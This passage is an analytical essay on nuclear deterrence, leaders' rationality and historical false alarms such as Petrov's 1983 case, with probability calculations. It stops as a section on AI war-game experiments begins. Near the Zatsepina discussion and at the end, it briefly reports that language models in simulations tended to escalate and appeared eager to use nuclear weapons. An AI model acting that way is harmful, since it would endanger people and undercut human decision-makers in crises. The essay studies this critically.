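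Deterrence can work on a leader who reasons poorly, as long as the prospect of retaliation is frightening enough. A leader warned of an incoming attack has a harder task, because the evidence may be wrong and either mistake would be terrible. Most of the academic argument about rationality concerns the decision to attack, whereas much of the worry about AI concerns the response to a warning.

### Waltz's argument from obvious costs

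The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case that leaders need no special wisdom to be deterred. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he first explains why conventional threats so often fail. Nobody can predict the course of a conventional war with much confidence, defeat is distant, and even the loser expects to survive, so leaders can persuade themselves that they will win with few losses. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War this way, acting hastily on little information. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 even though its hopes depended on a series of unlikely events.

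With nuclear weapons, leaders must estimate whether they would survive a war rather than whether they would win it, and this doesn't require a close comparison of the two armies. An adversary who can deliver ten warheads can wreck ten cities, and the decision is the same if the true number is five or twenty. Waltz returned to this theme in his 1990 article *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, where he wrote of "easy calculations of what one country can do to another".

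The formula p × C > G shows how far an attacker can misjudge the risk and still be deterred. If an attacker would lose twice as much from defeat in a conventional war as it would gain from victory, the threat of defeat deters it only while it thinks defeat is more than 50 per cent likely. If the true figure is 60 per cent, a slightly optimistic estimate can tip the decision towards war. If the attacker would lose 100 times as much from nuclear retaliation as it would gain, it could underestimate a 60 per cent chance of retaliation almost sixtyfold and still be deterred.

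That margin helps only if the attacker expects some weapons to survive a first strike. Waltz thinks this expectation is hard to remove, because an attacker would have to be certain that it knew the number and location of every warhead. In 1962, American air commanders promised that they could destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee all of them. An attacker with an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 warheads has only about a 12 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99 per cent for each warhead, the figure rises to 82 per cent, which still leaves nearly a one in five chance of losing a city. The argument therefore depends on both how well states can hide their forces and how leaders think.

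Waltz denied assuming that leaders are rational, though critics often say he did. Mearsheimer quotes him as writing that his general theory of international politics "requires no assumptions of rationality". In that theory, states often behave foolishly and the system punishes them, while states that follow successful practices tend to do better. Mearsheimer objects that a theory that cannot predict what great powers will do is unlikely to predict the results of their actions. The objection is stronger for nuclear weapons, since a state can hardly learn from a punishment that destroys it. Leaders would have to foresee the punishment. Waltz thinks fear is enough to make them do so, and he points out that "deter" literally means to stop someone by frightening them.

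Waltz's main evidence is the behaviour of rulers whom others called irrational. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain when it seemed that British troops might come. Muammar Qaddafi of Libya showed restraint in 1977 after Egyptian air strikes on one of his bases. Waltz cites the scholar Shai Feldman's explanation that such leaders do not make intricate calculations but are "sensitive to costs". Amin is a poor example, though, because his army invaded Tanzania in 1978 and the Tanzanian counter-attack drove him from power the following year. Waltz could answer that Amin would not have taken this gamble if Tanzania had had nuclear weapons. But the threats that restrained Amin and Qaddafi were also conventional, so the examples are weak evidence either way.

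The record of nuclear-armed rivals is better evidence, since they have avoided all-out war with one another for some eight decades. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, who expects accidents and organisational failures, debated this record with Waltz for years. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. If 1 in 100 leaders could not be deterred, a figure chosen purely for illustration, and nine states each changed leader every ten years, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that at least one of the 90 leaders in a century was undeterrable. That leader would still need an occasion for war and officers willing to obey, so the figure is not a probability of nuclear war. But it shows that an argument about typical leaders cannot settle the matter.

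### What the psychological critics dispute

Psychological critics attack different parts of this case, and Robert Jervis's *Rational Deterrence* (1989) focuses on leaders' beliefs. Theorists usually take a leader's beliefs and values as given and work out what the leader will do, but Jervis objects that much of the explanation lies in how leaders came to hold them. A warning that seems unmistakable to the government issuing it may look like a bluff, or like preparation for an attack, to the government receiving it. This criticism is compatible with leaders choosing consistently, because a leader who misreads a threat can still reason well from the misreading.

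In the journal *World Politics*, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein dispute the idea that leaders attack when they see a weak opponent and hold back when they see a strong one. In many of their historical cases, leaders challenged an opponent because they felt vulnerable themselves, at home or abroad, and that pressure led them to discount warnings. A stronger threat may not deter such leaders and could make them feel more vulnerable. Waltz concedes that a state may attack for political reasons without expecting military victory, citing Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973. Israel was already widely thought to have nuclear weapons or to be able to assemble them quickly. Egypt was trying to recover territory it had lost in 1967, not to destroy Israel, so fear may have limited the war even though it did not prevent it.

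More recent critics rely on experimental psychology. Traditional decision theory treated people's departures from rational choice as small and random. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in the *Introduction* to a journal roundtable on new military technologies, argue that the departures are large and systematic, and call the presumption of rationality "untenable". If advisers make random errors in a crisis, some will be too hopeful and others too fearful, so a leader who listens to them all may still reach a sensible view. But consulting more advisers only makes the leader more confident if they are all overconfident.

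McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, focuses on four biases, three of which mainly distort beliefs. The first is overconfidence, which means being more confident than accurate. In war-game experiments that she and colleagues published in 2006, overconfident players were more likely to attack because they expected to win, and this was especially true of men. People can correct overconfidence if they get frequent feedback, which is why weather forecasters are good at predicting rain, but leaders get almost no feedback on their judgements about nuclear war.

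The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own projects to take less time and money than similar projects have in the past. McDermott's example is Vladimir Putin, who expected the invasion of Ukraine to be over in three days. The illusion of validity is the tendency to trust predictions too much when they fit a coherent story. She cites an experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, whose participants rated a nuclear war that followed a conflict between the Soviet Union and NATO as more likely than a nuclear war from any cause. That is impossible, because the second category includes the first. A leader who hears a coherent account of an enemy's preparations might make the same mistake, and intelligence software that combines scattered reports into a single picture could make the mistake more likely.

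The fourth bias is the prominence effect. When people have to justify a choice, they tend to let the value that is easiest to defend override all the others. For a leader this is usually the safety of the country's own citizens, so almost any amount of harm to foreigners can seem justified if it appears to protect them. McDermott takes the idea from the psychologist Paul Slovic. Slovic and Lin, who have written together about nuclear decisions in the digital age, also argue that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a million deaths do not seem ten times as bad as a hundred thousand. These tendencies undermine the assumption that leaders weigh outcomes consistently. They also challenge the assumption that leaders are prudent, because a leader trying to protect the nation may choose the course most likely to destroy it.

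It is unclear how much this damages Waltz's case, because most of the evidence concerns ordinary decisions by people with little at stake, and the same biases may not persist when a leader could lose a capital city. The war in Ukraine is a more relevant test. Putin badly misjudged a conventional war, just as McDermott would expect. Yet Russia has not used nuclear weapons, and NATO governments have sent advanced weapons while avoiding direct combat. Putin was reckless about a war he expected to win easily and more careful about one that could destroy his country, which is roughly the difference Waltz describes. Still, Trinkunas and Lin recall that in the autumn of 2022 the Biden administration seriously feared Russia would use nuclear weapons on the battlefield.

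The biases are more dangerous when the likelihood of retaliation is in doubt. McDermott asks what would happen if an arrogant leader did not believe that the other side could retaliate. Waltz's wide margin would then disappear, because even an enormous loss multiplied by a probability near zero gives a small expected loss. New weapons encourage this belief because their owners have seldom tried them in war and can easily overrate them, and at least one side must be wrong if both think their technology is superior.

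Irrationality can also strengthen deterrence. Retaliation cannot undo the damage of a first strike, so a strictly calculating victim might not retaliate. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi argue in *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'* (2017) that the threat is still credible because everyone knows how strongly people want revenge. In their view, this desire evolved partly because it deters attacks, and it deters best when people seek revenge for its own sake, without weighing the consequences. Threats on behalf of allies are harder to believe because an attack on someone else's city arouses less desire for revenge. States sometimes station a few troops in an allied country partly so that an attack would kill them and make their own country want revenge.

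The evolutionary part of this argument is hard to test, and a leader cannot simply choose to appear vengeful. Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he was angry enough to do anything, including use nuclear weapons, but the tactic does not seem to have worked. If the desire for revenge does make threats credible, it may also make leaders less fit to judge a warning, a danger that the 2017 article largely leaves aside. They may strike back after a false report of attack, and in a later article, McDermott warns that leaders might retaliate before considering the consequences.

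### How willing people are to use nuclear weapons

Leaders might also hold back for moral reasons. Some scholars describe a nuclear taboo, a sense that using nuclear weapons is unthinkable whatever the advantages. If the taboo were strong, a human decision-maker would have a reason for restraint that does not depend on calculation. Survey experiments give little support for a strong taboo, at least among the American public.

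Daryl Press, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the taboo in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Participants read an invented news story in which terrorists were building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria, and then chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on it. The researchers varied how likely each strike was to succeed. When both had a 90 per cent chance, about 19 per cent of participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance was 45 per cent, about half did. Many of the participants who rejected the nuclear strike when the odds were equal therefore seem to have done so for practical reasons and not on principle.

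Sagan and Valentino used a much bloodier scenario in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). They told a representative sample of Americans that Iran had attacked an American warship and that the two countries were at war. The United States could continue a ground invasion that would kill some 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 per cent preferred it when it would kill two million. In both versions, about 59 per cent said they would approve if the president had already ordered the strike, so the higher death toll did not reduce approval, much as Slovic and Lin would predict.

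Neither experiment shows that leaders would make the same choice. The participants answered within minutes, without advice or responsibility for the outcome, whereas a president would hear from allies, lawyers and officers and would have to live with the result. But the approval figures suggest that public revulsion would not reliably restrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons.

The results also do not contradict Waltz, because neither Iran nor the terrorists could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Without fear of such retaliation, participants showed only a fairly weak inhibition against using nuclear weapons. This supports his view that fear is the main restraint, and gives some reason to doubt that human conscience could replace it.

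### Two ideas of deterrence

Even without these biases, leaders can misread each other if they understand deterrence differently. Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that Russia and the West do, and that AI could worsen the resulting misunderstandings.

The Western idea of deterrence centres on threatening a response. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back" and suggests taking action beforehand. Russian strategic deterrence continues in peace and war and combines nuclear forces with precision weapons, diplomacy and information operations. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy statement aims to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. Russian military thought also includes "reflexive control", which means shaping what opponents perceive so that they choose to do what Russia wants. According to one writer, Western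 analysts often miss these differences because they assume that Russian strategists think as they do.

Suppose that in a crisis Russia moves some mobile missiles out of their bases to hold NATO back. Western software built on the assumption that deterrence means threatening a response might classify the movement as preparation for an attack and recommend a higher alert. Russian software built on the assumption that pressure produces restraint might then classify the alert as proof that NATO was planning to strike. Both programs would have worked as their designers intended, but the result would be inadvertent escalation, in which a side acts deliberately without expecting the other to see the act as escalatory. Human control of launch would not prevent this misunderstanding.

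This argument is about whether beliefs are accurate, and it applies even if everyone is rational. Zatsepina says that her analysis is conceptual and makes no empirical claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. She cites public evidence of Russian interest, including a 2021 recommendation by defence ministry experts that AI should analyse the situation for decisions on strategic nuclear forces while officials keep the final say. That recommendation does not show what assumptions Russian engineers have built into any actual system.

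The argument has two other weaknesses. It probably draws too simple a contrast between Russia and the West. Trinkunas and Lin report the historian Francis Gavin's view that the United States never truly accepted that enemy nuclear weapons should deter it, and planned during the Cold War to make a nuclear war winnable. American doctrine therefore contains its own version of acting first, which Russian analysts could hardly overlook. It is also unclear how AI would worsen a mistake that analysts already make. Zatsepina argues that software would apply the same mistaken assumptions faster, and that a leader might trust its output as more objective than a human opinion. That is plausible, but AI could also help correct the mistake. A tool trained on Russian doctrine could show Western officials an interpretation they would have missed. Zatsepina mentions proposals to use AI in this way, but doubts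 that they would succeed without transparent software, agreed procedures and mutual trust.

Researchers could test at least part of the claim by giving the same sequence of military movements to two decision-support systems, one built on American doctrine and the other on Russian, and comparing their assessments of intent. If the systems diverged more than American and Russian analysts do, AI would be widening the gap. She cites a simulation in which language models tended to escalate, but it did not compare doctrines. She has identified a credible way for human judgement to go wrong but has not yet shown how likely it is.

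### Unfit leaders and sole authority

Besides the ordinary failings that all leaders share, some may be ill, impaired or exceptionally reckless. McDermott thinks the danger is greatest in personalist regimes, where one ruler dominates the state. Such rulers choose advisers for loyalty, so few people around them understand new technology and even fewer dare to deliver bad news. They also rose to power by trusting their instincts when others urged caution, which makes them more confident in those instincts later. They therefore have little reason to use the usual remedies for bias, such as asking a colleague to argue the opposite case.

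Democracies differ less from autocracies on this point than McDermott suggests. The American president answers to courts, voters and Congress on most matters but needs nobody's consent to order a nuclear strike. A dominant prime minister could control the Indian or Pakistani council. Elected leaders can also avoid disagreement. McDermott recalls that Jimmy Carter, frustrated by his secretary of state's opposition to the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, held the decisive meetings when the secretary could not attend.

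Her hardest case is a narcissistic leader with a painful terminal illness, who might not mind if everyone else died too. In the formula, the personal cost C is then almost zero, so even a trivial gain could justify an attack. Such a leader could reason consistently and hold accurate beliefs about the enemy. Neither information nor deliberation would help, because the problem is what the leader wants. Most terminally ill people don't want this, and no leader has yet used nuclear weapons out of despair. Trinkunas and Lin raise the more common problems of stress, age and poor mental health, which can distort judgement without removing the wish to survive.

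An unfit leader still needs other people to carry out a nuclear order, and they presumably want to live. But the prompt obedience that makes American retaliation credible would also help a deranged president, and the duty to refuse illegal orders does not cover an order that is legal but catastrophic. During Nixon's last days in office in 1974, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly asked commanders to check any unusual order from the White House with him. He had no clear authority to block a nuclear order, so the precaution depended on commanders' willingness to follow an informal request.

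A formal check would require a second official to approve any first use of nuclear weapons but leave the president free to retaliate alone. The delay would matter little, since no enemy missiles would be on their way. If two people each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of approving a reckless strike, the chance that both would approve it would be 1 in 10,000. In practice, their decisions would not be independent, because presidents appoint and dismiss the officials most likely to fill the role. A more independent official, such as a congressional leader, would be a stronger check but might know less about the crisis. Allies who rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first would also have reason to worry that the second official might refuse.

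Waltz argues that deterrence needs only fear of destruction, and remarks that "Rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule". This is a strong reply to the claim that overconfidence, age or a violent temper makes a leader undeterrable, since frightened people avoid danger without calculating. The argument is weaker for a leader who no longer cares about surviving, and it fails for one who is sure that the enemy cannot retaliate. Such leaders are probably rare, but a system of sole authority must work whoever holds the office.

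Fear also pushes a leader towards launching if the country's missiles are vulnerable and an attack seems to have begun. Waltz saw this danger, and one of his conditions for a safe deterrent is that its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm. A state that plans to launch on warning does not meet that condition. Its safety depends on someone being able to tell a real attack from a false alarm, and fear does not improve that judgement.

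## What past false alarms show

Since states began to watch for missiles, every warning of a nuclear attack has been false, and nobody has launched in response to one. This is the main evidence that people can tell a false alarm from a real attack. Most of it comes from five cases between 1960 and 1995, which differ a good deal in what the warning systems showed and why people doubted it.

### From the Moon to a Norwegian rocket

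On 5 October 1960 a new radar station at Thule in Greenland warned NORAD that Soviet missiles were approaching, with a stated probability of 99.9 per cent. The station corrected the error before NORAD had informed the president. Its radar signals had bounced off the Moon, which was rising over Norway, and the computer had mistaken the echoes for missiles. RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, quotes this account from Nathan Orlando, an American political scientist. Popular versions add that a NORAD officer asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was and learned he was at the United Nations in New York. The programmers had apparently not thought of the Moon, so the 99.9 per cent estimate did not account for the actual source of the echoes.

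On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a massive Soviet attack. Software for simulating such an attack had somehow got into the live warning system, and officers found the mistake by checking the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. The Arms Control Association recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, heard that 2,200 missiles were coming. By his own account, he was a minute away from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned that the alarm was false. But *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), an article on the Russian Nuclear Forces Project website, links this "3am phone call" to an alarm seven months later, so the story may combine two incidents.

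The same article reconstructs the 1980 alarms from declassified documents, which disagree on some details. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, and the command centre in the Pentagon each had a screen with NORAD's count of incoming missiles, next to direct data from some of the sensors. In the early hours of 3 June the counts went wrong:

| Time | What the screens showed | What people did |
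|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | By one account, SAC called NORAD, which had detected nothing |
| 02:27 | | SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 02:28–02:29 | SAC's screen cleared | NORAD gave the all-clear, and the crews stopped their engines but stayed aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
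| 02:39–02:40 | Probably the Pentagon: 220 land-based missiles that had already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference, and NORAD judged the data false |
| 02:49 | | The duty officer moved to a higher-level conference |
| 02:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 02:54–02:58 | | NORAD formally reported no attack, and the conference and SAC's alert ended |

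There were good reasons to doubt the warning from the start, since the sensors showed nothing, the screens disagreed, and 220 missiles had supposedly landed without anyone noticing. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the incident, found that in the ten minutes after 02:39 every command post was convinced the data were wrong. The duty officer still raised the level of the conference at the end of those ten minutes. The senators thought this was meant to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but that explanation is too generous, according to the 2023 article.

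Three days later the false reports returned, after technicians restored the computers' earlier configuration to reproduce the fault. Although people already knew the system was unreliable, SAC sent its crews to start their engines again and continued its alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon ended its conference. The cause was a 47-cent chip that inserted the digit 2 into messages NORAD constantly sent to test its lines.

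Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that processed data from new early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a screen showed the word "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and within minutes had reported five American missiles. Sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. According to Physics Today, he later said the main one was that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing, although they would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he added that the alert seemed too clean because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which he doubted was possible in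 the circumstances. He was never certain, and thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50.

In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was a Black Brant carrying scientific instruments. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Ramirez recalls in *The Petrov guardrail* that President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase activated. The alarm ended within minutes, once it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The radar had correctly detected a rocket, and people had to work out what it was for. A single rocket was less reassuring than the small number of missiles reported in Petrov's case, because an attacker might begin with one high-altitude explosion to blind the radars.

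### What Petrov did

Accounts of Petrov disagree about whether he kept the warning from his superiors. Orlando writes that he did nothing, and the Arms Control Association says he refused to pass on the alert. The BBC's article contains two versions. Near the beginning it says Petrov decided not to report the launches, but further down it says he telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

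Petrov reported a malfunction. According to the best source, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a study by a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, he looked for visual confirmation of the launch, recognised the alarm as false and reported that assessment to the command centre above him. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), which draws on the journalist David Hoffman's history of the period, gives the same account. Rival accounts, in which he reported nothing, probably grew out of loose wording. For example, Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) states that Petrov "did not report an incoming attack", which is true but could easily be read as saying that he made no report at all.

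Petrov probably could not have hidden the alarm. Podvig told Korducki that any launch alert moved up the chain of command automatically. In his own paper, Podvig is more cautious and says that lower command centres may have had to confirm some alarms before passing them on. Either way, Petrov's superiors could accept or reject his advice, and his silence would not have been a veto.

It is also doubtful that he prevented a nuclear war, although the BBC describes retaliation as almost certain if he had reported an attack. Podvig told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button". The Soviet Union had considered launch on warning and rejected it in favour of riding out an attack before retaliating. After the General Staff had validated an alarm, its duty officer would have set up a call that probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General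 Staff. They could have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but launched nothing. The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and even then the leaders could have decided not to respond.

If Podvig is right, the worst likely result of a mistake by Petrov was a preliminary command. That would still have been dangerous in the autumn of 1983, because American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces getting ready to fire. Podvig also warns that there are almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents, and that the system technically allowed a launch on warning. He still praises Petrov's courage in contradicting a computer that the Soviet military was fiercely proud of.

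A Russian officer in the same position might matter more today. Since 2020 Russian doctrine has allowed the use of nuclear weapons in response to reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extended this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. But Podvig thinks these clauses may serve to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the basic procedure has probably not changed.

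### Orlando's case for human error

Orlando builds a general argument on such cases in "Salvific User Error", an article in *Survival* 68.2 (April-May 2026), the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. "Salvific" means bringing salvation, and the errors are departures from instructions. As RTVI summarises and quotes him, he starts from the strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, who thought deterrence depended on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, and he connects all three with human involvement.

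Missiles fired between neighbours such as India and Pakistan leave less time for a decision than intercontinental ones, and Orlando thinks hypersonic weapons could reduce that time to three minutes. Some experts therefore want AI to guarantee retaliation. Orlando replies that a purely rational approach to deterrence leads to disaster. In his view, people have prevented nuclear war by following common sense instead of their instructions, and AI has neither conscience nor an intuitive grasp of consequences. He holds that doubt, fear and caution keep deterrence stable, even though they look like defects in an operator. AI could help with intelligence and data analysis but should not decide on a launch.

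This defence of human judgement is hard to reconcile with the more common one. Waltz trusts leaders to see the obvious consequences of nuclear war, while Orlando trusts people to sometimes act against calculation or procedure. Someone who relies on both claims has to explain why leaders will weigh consequences when they are tempted to attack, yet set calculation aside when a screen shows incoming missiles. Fear might explain both, since it can deter an attacker and make an officer hesitate, but Waltz recognised that it can also hasten a launch.

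Another problem with praising departures from procedure is that procedures also prevent unauthorised launches. An officer who broke them to fire would be making a user error too, but Orlando's title refers only to the errors that turned out well. Hesitation also weakens the threat of retaliation. Orlando partly concedes this when he considers states that ignore his advice. He writes that potential attackers will be less likely to attack if they suspect that retaliation would be automatic and free of human conscience.

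Orlando's cases also include too little disobedience to support his argument. In his account of Thule, the station corrected its report before the president heard of it, and he describes no one breaking a rule. In 1979 officers compared the display with the sensors, as warning crews are supposed to do. In June 1980 following checklists seems to have prolonged the alarm, which supports his argument, but nobody ended it by defying them. Only Petrov clearly departed from his instructions, which told him to base his decision on the computer's readings, but that doesn't settle whether his reasoning was sound.

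### Petrov's inference in numbers

Ramirez thinks he did, and writes that "by any formal metric, trusting a gut feeling over sensor data was irrational". A short calculation suggests the opposite. The figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that the chance of an American attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, that the satellites would detect 99 per cent of attacks, and that they raise a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of quiet nights, or about once every three years. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that an alarm is real:

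(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01, or 1 per cent.

In 10 million nights there would be 100 attacks, and the satellites would detect 99 of them. On the other nights they would raise about 10,000 false alarms. The system catches almost every attack and is rarely wrong on a quiet night, but attacks are so much rarer than faults that an officer who heard the siren would be facing a real attack only about once in a hundred times.

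The small number of missiles reported makes a real attack even less likely. If a fault is 50 times as likely as an attack to produce a report of only five missiles, the probability of an attack falls to about 0.02 per cent. For example, if half of all faults but only 1 in 100 attacks produce a report of about five missiles, about 5,000 false alarms would look like Petrov's for every real attack that did. The evidence therefore supported his conclusion, whether or not he reached it by calculation.

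The result depends heavily on the starting figure. An officer who expected war, and put the chance of attack that night at 1 in 1,000, would think an alarm about 50 per cent likely to be real. Allowing for the report of only five missiles would lower this to about 2 per cent, still a hundred times the earlier result. The factor of 50 also depends on a belief about American strategy. If the United States had planned to open with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership, a report of five would have been much less reassuring. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small attacks could also have exploited the habit.

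Repeated warnings from one instrument are weaker evidence than they seem. Whatever made the satellites report the first missile could easily make them report four more, so the later reports did little to confirm the first. The same applies to the 28 or 29 checks if they all relied on the same misleading image. A second kind of sensor helps more, but only once it could have detected an attack. If Petrov made his decision before real missiles would have risen into the radars' view, the lack of a radar detection was little evidence of a false alarm.

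A program could instantly reach Petrov's conclusion from the rarity of attacks and the small number of missiles. The Soviet system's "highest" rating presumably measured how closely the signal matched a launch, not the probability of war. An algorithm that treated the two as the same would have been badly designed, as would a rule that required a human officer to do so.

Petrov considered something that the warning system's designers had left out. This supports Orlando's argument better than the supposed irrationality of human beings does. Orlando argues that AI copes badly with unfamiliar situations, and cites CAPTCHAs and GPT-4's inability to explain its thinking. These examples already look dated, and he doesn't need them, because the designers of any warning system, with or without AI, may fail to foresee something like the rising Moon. A person outside the system can help if they have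 information the system lacks and time to use it.

### How much the record proves

If each false alarm carries the same risk p of ending in a launch, and the five alarms were independent, the chance that none of them led to a launch is (1 − p)⁵. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 45 per cent, so five alarms without a launch cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a risk as high as 45 per cent per alarm. The true risk is very probably much lower, but the evidence for that is knowledge of procedures, not the number of alarms. It would take about 300 alarms without a launch to bring the upper limit below 1 per cent.

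The upper limit falls if more than the five alarms are counted, but the lower figures describe the staff who sort routine signals. American command centres held more than 3,000 of the lowest-level conferences in 1979 and 1980, and counting all of them gives a limit of about 0.1 per cent. But almost all of them concerned real launches or other signals that staff quickly found harmless. Fewer than 100 a year seemed to threaten North America, and counting 200 of those over the two years gives a limit of about 1.5 per cent.

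Past false alarms are little evidence of how national leaders would decide. Before 1980, the United States had never held its highest-level conference, the one that brings in the president. Yeltsin in 1995 may be the only leader to have faced an alarm with the nuclear briefcase open, and one case without a launch cannot rule out even a 95 per cent chance that a leader in that position would launch. If the Soviet procedure survived, as Podvig believes, the briefcase would have served to issue a preliminary command before any launch order, so Yeltsin was further from firing than the open briefcase suggests.

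Engineering targets cannot fill this gap. Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Nobody could measure whether they had met that target, and it did not cover an authorised launch by leaders who believed a false report.

The sample of past false alarms is small and biased. If one had caused a general nuclear war, there might be no one left to record it, so any list of cases will contain few or no disasters. Among the alarms that ended safely, those with a dramatic human decision are easiest to remember. This helps explain why Petrov's alarm is better known than the 1980 alarms, in which no individual stood out as a hero and people kept following procedures long after they had stopped believing the data.

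Other cases are unknown because they were kept secret or never recorded. Petrov told nobody for ten years because he was ashamed that the system had failed. NORAD officials told the Senate that computers or communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year, but they had kept no record of these faults before June 1980. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, though the record is fragmentary. Much less is public about false alarms in China, India or Pakistan, so a list drawn almost entirely from two countries is weak evidence about the others.

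Luck also played a part. Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues would have reported an attack. If he was right, the assessment that reached headquarters depended on who was on duty, though the layers above him might have caught the mistake. The errors also happened to give officers reasons for doubt. The satellites reported five missiles rather than 500, and NORAD's faulty chip sent different numbers to different screens. If a fault had shown several hundred missiles to two kinds of sensor at once, even an excellent officer would have had little reason to doubt it.

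Even a perfect record would not show that people did better than a machine would have. A simple automatic rule to ignore any display that the sensors contradict would have dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. It might also have ended Petrov's alarm, but only after the radars had had time to detect any missiles. The rule would have failed in 1995, because the rocket was real. The case for a person is strongest where the missing information lies outside the sensors, as with Khrushchev's visit to New York or Norway's notice of the launch.

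### When people made the danger

People caused much of the trouble in past false alarms, although histories usually describe a faulty machine and a sensible human being. The false attack of 1979 began as an exercise that someone had written, and neither the software nor the procedures kept it out of the live system. In 1980 a broken chip produced a false report of a missile attack because of how engineers had designed a test message. SAC's staff then rushed bomber crews to their aircraft because their procedures assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute.

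The 2023 article on the June 1980 false alarm concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The operators had direct data showing no attack but still gave great weight to a display of random numbers, which resembles automation bias. Their checklists had no step for reporting that they distrusted the machine, and they did not invent one. The article raises the question of what would have happened if the display had been an assessment by a sophisticated AI. Calling NORAD did little to resolve the uncertainty even in 1980, and it would help less if NORAD's staff could not explain how the software had reached its conclusion.

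The confusion led Hart and Goldwater to fear that an enemy might introduce false data to paralyse the warning system. That fear is reasonable, but sound judgement depends on what a person has learned to expect, and an operator trained to think this way could read an obvious malfunction as the opening of an attack.

In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a programme called VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad looked for signs that the West was preparing one, such as lights burning late in ministries or unusual efforts to collect blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues reported such signs without believing in them, because Moscow had asked for them. The programme also fed large amounts of data into a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. People chose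 the indicators, collected the reports and read the results, and at each stage they had reasons to confirm the original suspicion.

VRYAN risked raising the starting probability of an attack in the calculation above without good evidence that one was coming. Petrov's alarm came when the Soviet military already feared an attack. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the tension over new American missiles in Europe and NATO's plans for Able Archer 83, an exercise that autumn. Three weeks before the alarm, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 civilians on board.

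In November 1983, the NATO exercise Able Archer rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in Europe with unusual realism. Korducki writes that the Kremlin misread it as a possible prelude to an attack, though historians disagree about how alarmed Soviet leaders were. The exercise was real, and no sensor had failed. Chatham House therefore contrasts it with Petrov's case and treats it as a lesson in how the chief decision-makers misread each other. A human veto over launch offers little protection when the leader shares the misreading.

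A person on the Western side did help to calm the crisis. When some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on alert, Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer, advised his commander not to raise the alert level of American forces in response. An official American review in 1990 concluded that the officers had acted correctly but on instinct, without guidance that reflected how worried Moscow might be. Matching the Soviet alert would have been an ordinary precaution, but it could have given Soviet intelligence the sign it was looking for.

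## How people and AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

The history of false alarms cannot show whether people judge better than a machine would, because people made the decision every time. Researchers can let a machine decide in a war game, an exercise in which players act as leaders in a crisis. Since 2024 several teams have given these roles to large language models, and press reports have described the models as eager to use nuclear weapons. But few of the experiments put people and models in the same crisis, so most show how models behave but not whether people would do better.

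### The first experiments

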